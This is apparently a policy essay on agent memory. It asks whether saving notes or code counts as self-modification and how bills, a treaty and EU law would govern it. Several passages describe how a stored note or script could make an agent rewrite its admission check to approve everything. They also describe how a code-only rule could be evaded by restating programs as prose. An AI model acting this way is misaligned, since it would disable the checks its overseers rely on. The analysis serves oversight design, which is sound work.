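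A meta-level item can be code or text. A program with access to the harness's files could replace the admission check with one that passes everything. A note such as "Lessons about this supplier don't need checking" could have a similar effect if the model that reviews new lessons reads it. Kang's agent already keeps the rules for maintaining its memory in a text file. A function that only clicks around the supplier's website is also code, but it can't change the harness.

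The answer therefore depends on which files the agent can change and which stored texts reach the models that write and judge new items, and it can't be determined just from whether an item is a note or a program.

The answer also depends on what "harness" means. *SIA* (2026) uses the word only for the fixed parts of an agent outside the weights, such as its system prompt and the code that carries out its actions, and excludes anything the model writes. Chen and colleagues use it more broadly, so that an agent alters its harness every time it saves anything. The question is only useful if it concerns the software that assembles the context, runs the actions and admits new items to memory.

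Some agents do rewrite that software. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own code, keeps an archive of the versions and evaluates them on coding benchmarks instead of requiring proof that each change is an improvement. It is much closer to self-modification than an agent that saves notes or functions.

### The argument that text is a program too

The best argument against distinguishing stored code from stored notes compares a language model to an ordinary computer. New software lets a computer do something new without changing its processor. On this view, a model with fixed weights is like the processor, and a note in its context is a program in English that the model runs.

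The point that code can run without the model then looks weaker too. A Python function is also text, which the Python interpreter processes on every run. The only difference is whether a language model or an interpreter reads the stored text.

Some software combines code and notes. Roitman describes NOOA, a framework from Nvidia in which a programmer can write a function with three dots in place of its code. When the function runs, a language model reads its English description and carries it out. In a research assistant, for example, the model follows the description of a function called `summarize` to turn a paper's abstract into a structured summary. The framework checks that the answer has the right fields and makes the model try again if it doesn't. The caller writes one line, just as with `download_invoice`, and doesn't need to know whether the function's steps are written in Python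 or English. An agent that saved such a function would have an executable skill whose steps are a written note.

Ren and colleagues take a similar view of skills in general. They regard a skill as the update it makes to the agent, and tools, instructions and memory entries as just different places to store that update.

*Memento-Skills* puts this into mathematics:

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

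M is the memory, and c is one of the skills in it. μ is the chance that the agent retrieves c in situation s, and p is the chance that the fixed model then takes action a. Multiplying the two and summing over all the skills gives the agent's policy.

Suppose the invoice agent's memory contains one item, a note on naming files. With that note in its context, the model opens "Documents" first 10% of the time. Then the agent saves "The supplier keeps invoices under Documents", which raises the figure to 90% whenever the agent retrieves it. If it retrieves the new note 60% of the time and the old one otherwise, the policy becomes

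0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58

With these invented numbers, the chance rises from 10% to 58% without any change to the model. The same formula applies if the new item is a function, because c can contain instructions, code or both.

*Memento-Skills* therefore treats every write to memory as an update to the policy. It compares the agent's cycle to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between estimating how good a policy is and improving it. Writing a task's lessons into a skill corresponds to estimating the policy's quality, and retrieving the revised skill for the next task corresponds to improving the policy. In a comic dialogue in the paper, a professor insists that this "is not a metaphor – it is a mathematical identity".

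The theory comes with two results from an earlier paper, *Memento 2*. One is a proof that, under certain conditions, this process converges to the best policy for choosing among stored items. The other is a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy:

shortfall ≤ 2R / (1 − γ)² × (ε + δ)

R is the largest possible reward, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. The term ε is the model's error on tasks that differ from anything in memory, and δ is the retrieval error. Both errors should shrink as the memory fills up.

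This guarantee is informative only when ε + δ is smaller than 1 − γ. If every reward is between −R and R, the values of two policies can't differ by more than 2R / (1 − γ) anyway. With γ = 0.9, the two errors would have to total less than 0.1. The paper's best retrieval model ranked the right skill first for only 60% of 140 test queries, so the retrieval error may well have been larger than that. But the claim that a write changes the policy depends only on the formula for π, which is sound.

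There is a different problem with the claim. To make the theory work, *Memento-Skills* also counts the memory as part of the agent's situation:

x = (s, M)

If an agent's memory counts as part of its situation, saving a note puts the agent in a new situation, one in which it knows more. The policy that turns situations into actions stays the same as long as the retrieval rule does. Schmidhuber treats stored memories in a similar way. If memory instead counts as part of the policy, saving a note changes the policy. Both descriptions fit the same agent, and both apply to functions as well as notes. Asking whether the policy changed therefore can't distinguish code from text, or settle whether saving either one is self-modification.

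### What a model can refuse and what code repeats

One reply is that a model can depart from a note it has read, while a processor must execute its code. In the formula for π, a note makes some actions more likely but usually leaves the others possible. Once a function is running, its code and the current page determine the next click. The Reflexion agent could use the correct half of its half-wrong comment about the lamp, which a processor couldn't have done with half-wrong code.

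This freedom has limits, as the results with outdated GitLab notes suggest. An agent can also decline to call a function, or open the file and rewrite it, as the stronger models did with their robot skills. But it has to refuse a function before the call, while it can stop following a note at any step.

The other reply is that code runs the same way each time, so a test of `download_invoice` in October is good evidence of how it will behave in November, provided the website stays the same. A successful trial of a note is weaker evidence because the model may respond differently to the same words next time.

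That proviso matters because the sorting function stopped working when Wang and colleagues tried it on Target's website, although its instructions hadn't changed. A note that said "sort the products by price" could still have worked there, because the model could have looked for another way to sort. A function that calls a language model, as in NOOA, doesn't even follow the same steps every time.

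Both replies describe real differences, but they are differences of degree. Stored items vary in how much judgment a model uses in turning them into action. A vague hint leaves a lot of room for judgment, a detailed checklist leaves less, and a running function usually leaves none. Code is closer to self-modification in that its effects are more direct and one call can set off many others. But it doesn't necessarily change a deeper part of the agent. A firm that let its invoice agent save functions for only one website, but also let it rewrite its own system prompt, would be limiting the smaller change more strictly.

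## Whether rules should treat stored code and stored notes differently

People who draft rules on self-improving AI mostly have model training in mind and seldom mention what an agent saves between tasks. Whether a rule covers the invoice agent therefore tends to depend on a definition written for another purpose.

### Plans to stop AIs from improving AIs

In 2024 the advocacy group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, for at least 20 years. One of its conditions is that no AI may improve another AI. A critic called this either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the condition applies only to "found systems", meaning AI systems found by mathematical optimization, and not to AIs or other code that humans write.

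The function `download_invoice` fits neither description, because no optimization procedure found it and no human wrote it. A model typed it out, and that model is a found system, since training found its weights. If the condition limits what found systems may do, the agent may not improve itself by saving a function or a note, because the same model writes both for the same purpose. If the condition limits only changes to found systems, it covers neither, because the weights stay the same. A library like Voyager's could also be called "found", since the agent tries programs and keeps the ones that work, but so could a collection of notes, which agents also select by trial and error. On all of these readings, code and notes get the same treatment.

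The critic wasn't satisfied with the narrower definition, because nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, runs on weights found by optimization. That complaint is fair when applied to the wider reading, which would stop an office assistant from remembering where a supplier keeps its invoices. Another critic thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centers won't easily stop improvements in AI algorithms. Agents' memory is an example, since a firm can let an agent build a skill library without owning a data center. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, from a 2025 hackathon, Giftson T (2025) also found vague definitions and technically unsound policies on AI capabilities in the plan.

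Gordon Worley's *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* applies more clearly to both stored code and stored notes. In control theory, an open-loop system carries out a plan without reacting to the results, while a closed-loop system uses the results to adjust. Worley would restrict AI that can change its own behavior without a training process that involves a person. An open-loop AI needs someone else to improve it, which gives that person a chance to notice problems.

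Worley admits that some systems look open-loop but aren't, such as a language model that never changes but uses memory to alter its behavior. The invoice agent is one of these, whether it saves a sentence or a function.

A commenter suggested a narrower definition that also requires the system to feed back an evaluation of its own performance. An agent that only rereads a log of its actions might then be open-loop, while one that judges each task and saves a lesson would be closed-loop. This definition would separate some memory systems from others, but again not by whether they store text or code.

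Another objection was that factories have used closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s. Engineers keep these controllers safe by limiting the size and speed of their adjustments, which suggests that regulators could limit what feedback may change instead of forbidding feedback. Worley estimates that a moratorium would make people perhaps 20% safer, but that number is a guess.

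### Bills before Congress

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders's office called it "forthcoming legislation" (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), and Axios reported that its full text was not yet public that day (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The definitions below come from the sponsors' summary.

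*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. The ban covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities. It also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The act's summary doesn't mention memory, notes or stored programs.

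The phrase about easy modification could still cover stored skills and notes. Installing a folder of skills is about as easy as any modification, and good skills can raise a model's scores considerably. A regulator who tested only the bare model could therefore judge a system to be below the limit when adding a good library would put it above. This applies whether the library contains text or code. The summary also proposes a pause on "advanced AI development", without explaining whether that would include an agent adding to its own library.

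Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) bans nothing. The federal government's standards institute, NIST, signs agreements with AI developers to test frontier systems before release. The bill would require every such agreement to include two things:

- On request, the developer must disclose how far it used AI to research or develop the system, including an estimate of how much of that work no human reviewed.
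- The testing must measure the system's ability to do AI research and development on its own.

The bill's draft text doesn't mention stored notes or skills, and a developer that signs no agreement has no duties under it. The sponsors are concerned about AI that builds its successors. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides's office describes labs that increasingly use their own systems to write code and run experiments. The invoice agent's work is very different, but suppose a lab's agent saves a function that launches training runs and uses it to help build the next model. That work would count toward the disclosure whether the agent used the function or followed a written procedure. The function might raise the estimate of unreviewed work, though, because one call can replace dozens of separate steps.

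An older bill, Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (*S. 2938*), could treat stored code and stored notes differently, if only by accident. It would make developers of advanced AI take part in a federal testing program and hand over materials on request. The list of materials includes a system's "underlying code" and its "model weights or other adjustable parameters". A saved function is arguably part of the underlying code. A saved note is harder to place, though the list ends with a broad item on other aspects of the system. Legisletter's summary of the bill says the program must also assess systems that could modify themselves to get around human control, which an agent could try with either code or notes.

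The bill most relevant to ordinary office agents is probably the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on the day of Sanders and Casar's announcement. According to the news site Common Dreams, it would have NIST publish voluntary guidelines on how organizations can safely deploy agents. Such guidelines could address memory directly.

### A treaty built around training

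The draft treaty with the clearest definitions does not cover agents' memory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It defines a training run as any process that optimizes an AI's parameters, such as its weights. Its definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes anything that doesn't change the parameters, "such as prompting".

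An agent with a fixed model can therefore save as many notes and functions as it likes without a training run. Changing the definition to count the computation spent on memory wouldn't help much. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. The complete Metis system used 7.9 million tokens to build its store. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that comes to

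2 × 10¹¹ × 7.9 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

which is more than 6,000 times below the monitoring threshold. A limit on computation can't detect an agent that is learning in this way.

The treaty's research article might cover more. It restricts research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence, and the notes on it mention advances in algorithms for "inference", which means running a trained model. Research on much better memory systems for general-purpose agents could therefore be restricted, even if using an existing system isn't. The coalition's technical body could also later change what is restricted.

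Scher and colleagues accept that their framework concentrates on training, and that governments would also have to control the use of any model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research just by running. They accept that this would be more intrusive. In August 2025 they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter. That judgment looks weaker now that labs rely on their own models for research.

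### Foreseen and unforeseen changes in European law

The European Union's AI Act already has a test for systems that change after they go on sale. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee it in its initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a system changed in this way counts as new and needs a new assessment. The test covers high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit, so it probably wouldn't cover the invoice agent. The obligations for credit scoring apply from December 2, 2027, according to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026).

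European law can be stricter about a stored note than about stored code. Suppose an agent assesses loan applications, and its provider states in the original documentation that the agent may save functions made only of listed actions, once they pass certain tests. Saving such a function would be a planned change, which the Act doesn't count as a substantial modification. But a one-line note such as "Treat gaps in employment as a sign of high risk" could be a substantial modification if the provider never foresaw notes of that kind and this one made the system's decisions less accurate or less fair.

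*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* designs a credit agent around this provision. The model stays fixed, and every change to the harness has to pass an admission gate. But the design has no way to monitor bias, so it might not catch the harm that a note about employment gaps could do.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) sorts changes in agents into three groups. Retrieving documents and choosing tools from a documented list are fine if the provider assessed them in advance. Updating the weights after release may be a substantial modification. The hardest cases are agents whose behavior drifts, for example because they build up memory across sessions or combine their tools in new ways. An agent that retrieves its own notes belongs partly to the first group and partly to the third.

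The paper's remedy is to save regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, and to reassess the agent if its behavior moves too far from the original. It argues that a provider who can't trace such drift in a high-risk agent can't lawfully sell it. The remedy applies equally to notes and functions, since the snapshot includes both.

### Four rules and six stored items

None of these texts was written to decide whether rules should treat notes and code differently, so this section compares possible rules that would. Here, restricting an item means barring the agent from keeping it for later tasks unless a regulator or a firm's own security team has authorized that kind of item in advance.

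- Restrict both: the rule covers everything the agent saves.
- Restrict code: the rule covers only programs that the agent can run.
- Restrict by effect: the rule covers an item if it gives the agent new access, takes actions that are hard to undo with no person watching, or can change the harness or the checks on later items.
- Review both: the agent may keep anything that has passed a check and that a person has approved.

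| Stored item | Restrict both | Restrict code | Restrict by effect | Review both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact ("Invoices are under Documents") | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed after review |
| A procedure in words | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed, unless it guides how later items get in | Allowed after review |
| Code kept as an example | Restricted | Depends on the wording | Allowed | Allowed after review |
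| A tested routine that runs in a sandbox | Restricted | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed after a test and review |
| A tool with network credentials | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Allowed after a test and review |
| A script that edits the harness | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Allowed after a test and review |

The table applies only if each item is what its label suggests. A stored "fact" can be a password, which a rule based on an item's effects would restrict but a rule that covers only code would not.

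### Restricting everything an agent saves

A regulator who worries about self-improvement itself has little reason to exempt written notes. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a loop in which a system modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the updated version to do later tasks and make further changes. Under this definition, the system's harness includes its memory and skills as well as its code, so an agent can run the whole loop by editing a text file. A rule that covers both code and notes also avoids disputes over how to classify items that contain both, as many skill folders do.

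The rule would cover too much harmless behavior. It treats a note such as "Invoices are under Documents" the same as a script that rewrites the admission check, so a firm would have to seek authorization for both or do without memory.

A ban on saved lessons could achieve very little if the agent can still search its logs. In the ARC-AGI-3 experiments, an agent that could search the full record of the game hardly needed files of its own. But people need the logs to find out what an agent did, so the rule would have to let auditors read them while keeping the agent from doing so. The agent then couldn't look up its past mistakes.

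### Restricting only programs

Software can enforce most of this rule, because the harness has a list of the functions it can call by name and can block additions. The rule also addresses a real difference between code and notes, since a faulty program repeats its mistake on every call and passes it on to other programs. The agent still keeps its notes, which provided most of the benefit of memory in several experiments.

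But the items the rule restricts are not consistently the most dangerous ones in the table. It blocks a routine that has passed its tests and can't reach anything outside its sandbox, yet it allows a saved password and a note instructing the model that reviews new lessons to approve anything about a certain supplier.

The boundary between code and notes is also hard to define. If the rule covers only functions that the harness can call by name, an agent with a general command for running Python can store the same code as an "example" and run a copy later. A rule that covers all stored code forbids even a note with a single useful command. About four fifths of the software engineering skills that Cao and colleagues studied contain commands.

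*LACUNA* (2026) shows that the change from text to code can be gradual. Its skills, like NOOA's functions, can pass any part of their work to a language model. One example skill reviews a change to a program. The body of its simplest version is one line that instructs an agent to apply a checklist, and other versions do more of the work in ordinary code. A rule on code would have to specify whether the one-line version counts as a program, even though almost everything it does depends on an English instruction.

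### Rewriting a program as detailed prose

An agent, or the firm that runs it, could comply with a restriction on stored code by storing the same steps in words. For `download_invoice`, that means going back to the written steps.

The more worrying items can go the same way. In place of a tool with network credentials, the agent stores the password and a paragraph on how to log in. In place of a script that edits the harness, it stores a sentence:

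| Restricted under the rule on code | Allowed under the rule on code |
|---|---|
| A script that replaces the admission check with one that approves everything | "Before saving a lesson, open the file with the admission check and change it so that it approves everything." |

If the agent can edit files, either stored code or a stored note can disable the check. The note works only if the model follows it, which provides some protection, but the rule itself adds none.

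Written notes can substitute for stored code only to the extent that models follow them, and models can skip written steps. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) tested the effect of a change in wording on 80 programming tasks, chosen because the newer version of a written skill had gained a rule naming a particular command, option, file or other identifier. Four models received either the old version or the new one. The new version increased how often they took the required action by an average of 23 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 31). Adding a sentence can therefore reliably change how agents tend to act, but it doesn't guarantee what any one agent will do. The models included small ones and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is no longer current, and stronger models may follow written rules more closely.

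An agent also needs more steps to follow written notes than to run stored code, so restricting code would slow down an agent that works in bulk. A regulator who wants that effect could get it more reliably by directly limiting the number of invoices, emails or payments per day, and that limit would still work if the agent were allowed more steps. As models become more reliable at following long instructions, agents lose less accuracy by switching from code to notes, so the restriction will probably have less effect on what they can achieve.

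Unlike the allergy rule in User as Code, a written note can't run by itself. But even this difference is easy to remove, because a harness can start the model every morning with the note "Pay every invoice in the folder". No person is watching, and it matters little that a model reads the note first. A rule about unattended running should therefore depend on whether a person can step in, not on whether a model is involved.

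Of the four rules, only the restriction on code can be evaded by rewriting a program as prose with the same effect. A restriction on both forms would cover the prose too, as would a review requirement. A rule based on effects would exempt the rewritten item only if the rewriting removed the effect. It would still cover a password moved from code into a note, for example, because the password still gives access.

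### Restricting by effect

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the main argument for this approach. The survey separates changes to what a system uses from changes to its updater, the part that decides on later changes. A memory rule that governs future improvement belongs to the updater, whatever its format. The two kinds of change call for different amounts of evidence. For a contained change to a tool, it may be enough to test the tool and whatever depends on it. A change to the updater can affect many later decisions about what to accept, so someone has to reassess those decisions too.

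*Layered Mutability* (2026) similarly argues that self-modification becomes dangerous when it goes deeper than the people governing the system can observe. The paper's motivating example is Aineko, a live agent that can edit the files describing its own character and can act on the internet. The restriction on code might not apply to those edits if the files are plain text. Under a rule on effects, their treatment would depend on how much of the agent's later behavior the files control.

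A rule based on an item's effects is difficult to apply because somebody has to work out those effects before the agent uses the item. Two harmless skills can cause harm when combined, and a harmless written procedure can become harmful if a developer shows it to the model that decides which new lessons to store. Firms would also have an incentive to describe effects favorably, and a regulator would need skilled staff to challenge those descriptions. The restriction on code is crude, but even a small firm can tell whether it is complying.

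Limiting an agent's permissions is part of the answer, because nobody then has to foresee everything that each new stored item might do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that instructions to a model can't guarantee its behavior, so limits have to come from outside the model. The firm has to reassess stored items only when it changes the permissions. The agent could still do harm within its permissions, such as downloading the wrong invoice, but that is an ordinary business risk and hardly a reason for a law on self-improving AI.

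Access to the harness is the easiest of the three effects to define, because it depends on settings that an auditor can inspect.

### Review before reuse

Roitman recommends that a person review each skill an agent writes before it joins the library. Roitman also recommends running skills in a sandbox, keeping old versions and limiting the tools that skills can use, and warns that a system designed for mild forms of self-improvement can accidentally permit deeper ones if nobody constrains it carefully. A reviewer is well placed to notice when that starts to happen.

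*Skill∞* (2026), which describes a method for improving skills automatically, similarly recommends that people review both what an improved skill does and when the agent activates it, because the agent may activate it without the user's approval. A payment script that works correctly can still do harm if its description makes the agent use it on the wrong occasions, and someone who reviews only the code would miss this.

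A review is also useful only if the agent can't change the item afterwards. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that edits its own repository, including its prompts, tools, memory logic and review rules. Before adopting a change, the system runs automatic checks, records a digital fingerprint of the proposed files, and collects the reviewers' findings. It then checks the fingerprint again, and any further edit invalidates the review. Helper agents can propose changes but can't commit them to the live system. The procedure is the same for prompts and programs, and it shows that even a script that edits the harness can go through an orderly review. A law requiring human review would still have to state that a person, not only another model, makes the decision.

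People get tired, though, and an approval button is easy to press. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of harmful items and an attacker submits 20 of them. The chance that the reviewer catches them all is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so at least one gets through almost two times in three. The 95% is invented, and probably generous for long programs. Most reviewers will see very few harmful items among hundreds of good ones, which makes it harder to stay alert.

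*AI Agents Under EU Law* also warns, citing the legal scholar Fink, that the person who oversees an AI system can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that no one in that position could realistically have prevented. A firm might then treat the overseer's signature as a substitute for sandboxes and limited permissions.

Review also has the opposite fault from a ban, because it requires the same approval for code that needs different amounts of scrutiny. In the last column of the table, this happens with the script that edits the harness and the tested routine. A reviewer who spends the same time on both will spend too long on the routine or too little on the script.

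### What each rule would cost

The experiments with Metis and Agent Skill Induction give a rough idea of what an agent would lose under each rule. The table compares each rule with an agent that may keep both notes and ordinary functions on AppWorld, or functions on WebArena:

| Rule | Loss on AppWorld | Loss on WebArena | Main cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict both | 10.6 points | 7.7 points | Every task starts from nothing |
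| Restrict code | 4.4 points | 4.1 points | More steps, especially on long tasks |
| Restrict by effect | None | None | Assessing effects; losing some powerful tools |
| Review both | None, if reviewers approve the useful items | None, on the same condition | People's time |

The zeros are correct only if functions made of ordinary clicks and app commands have no restricted effects, which wouldn't be true of a function that makes payments. None of these experiments measured what agents lose when they can't save network tools or edit their harness.

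Restricting stored code would not necessarily make an agent perform much worse. On WebArena's shopping site, an agent that could only read its tested skills did nearly as well as one that could call them, and in the study by Feng and colleagues, the restriction would have raised the average score. On long, repetitive tasks, though, the loss could be much larger.

Review time depends on how many items an agent saves. If the two systems kept saving items at the rates they did on WebArena's shopping site, the site's 187 tasks would produce about 29 programs and 59 notes to review. At five minutes each, the programs would take about two and a half hours and the notes about five. A note may be quicker to review than a program, but having about twice as many notes would offset much of the time saved.

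The number of reviews depends on when they happen. In the ARC-AGI-3 runs, approving every script before the agent could save it would have required at least 2,319 reviews, mostly of scripts that the agents later abandoned. Reviewing scripts only when the agent wanted to reuse them unchanged would have required 70. Agents could avoid this later review by retyping code with small changes, but a rule that also covered rewritten scripts would have required only 593 reviews, about a quarter as many as approving every script before it was saved.

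A sensible rule would combine the last two approaches. Whether an item needs a person's approval would depend on its effects, and notes and functions that don't need approval would need only automatic checks, a log and limited permissions. The invoice agent could then save "Invoices are under Documents" and `download_invoice` without asking anyone. It would have to ask before saving a password, a payment routine, or anything that changes how it learns, whether as a note or as code. The automatic checks should still differ, since the harness can run a function on test inputs, while a note needs a record of where it came from and which other notes depend on it.
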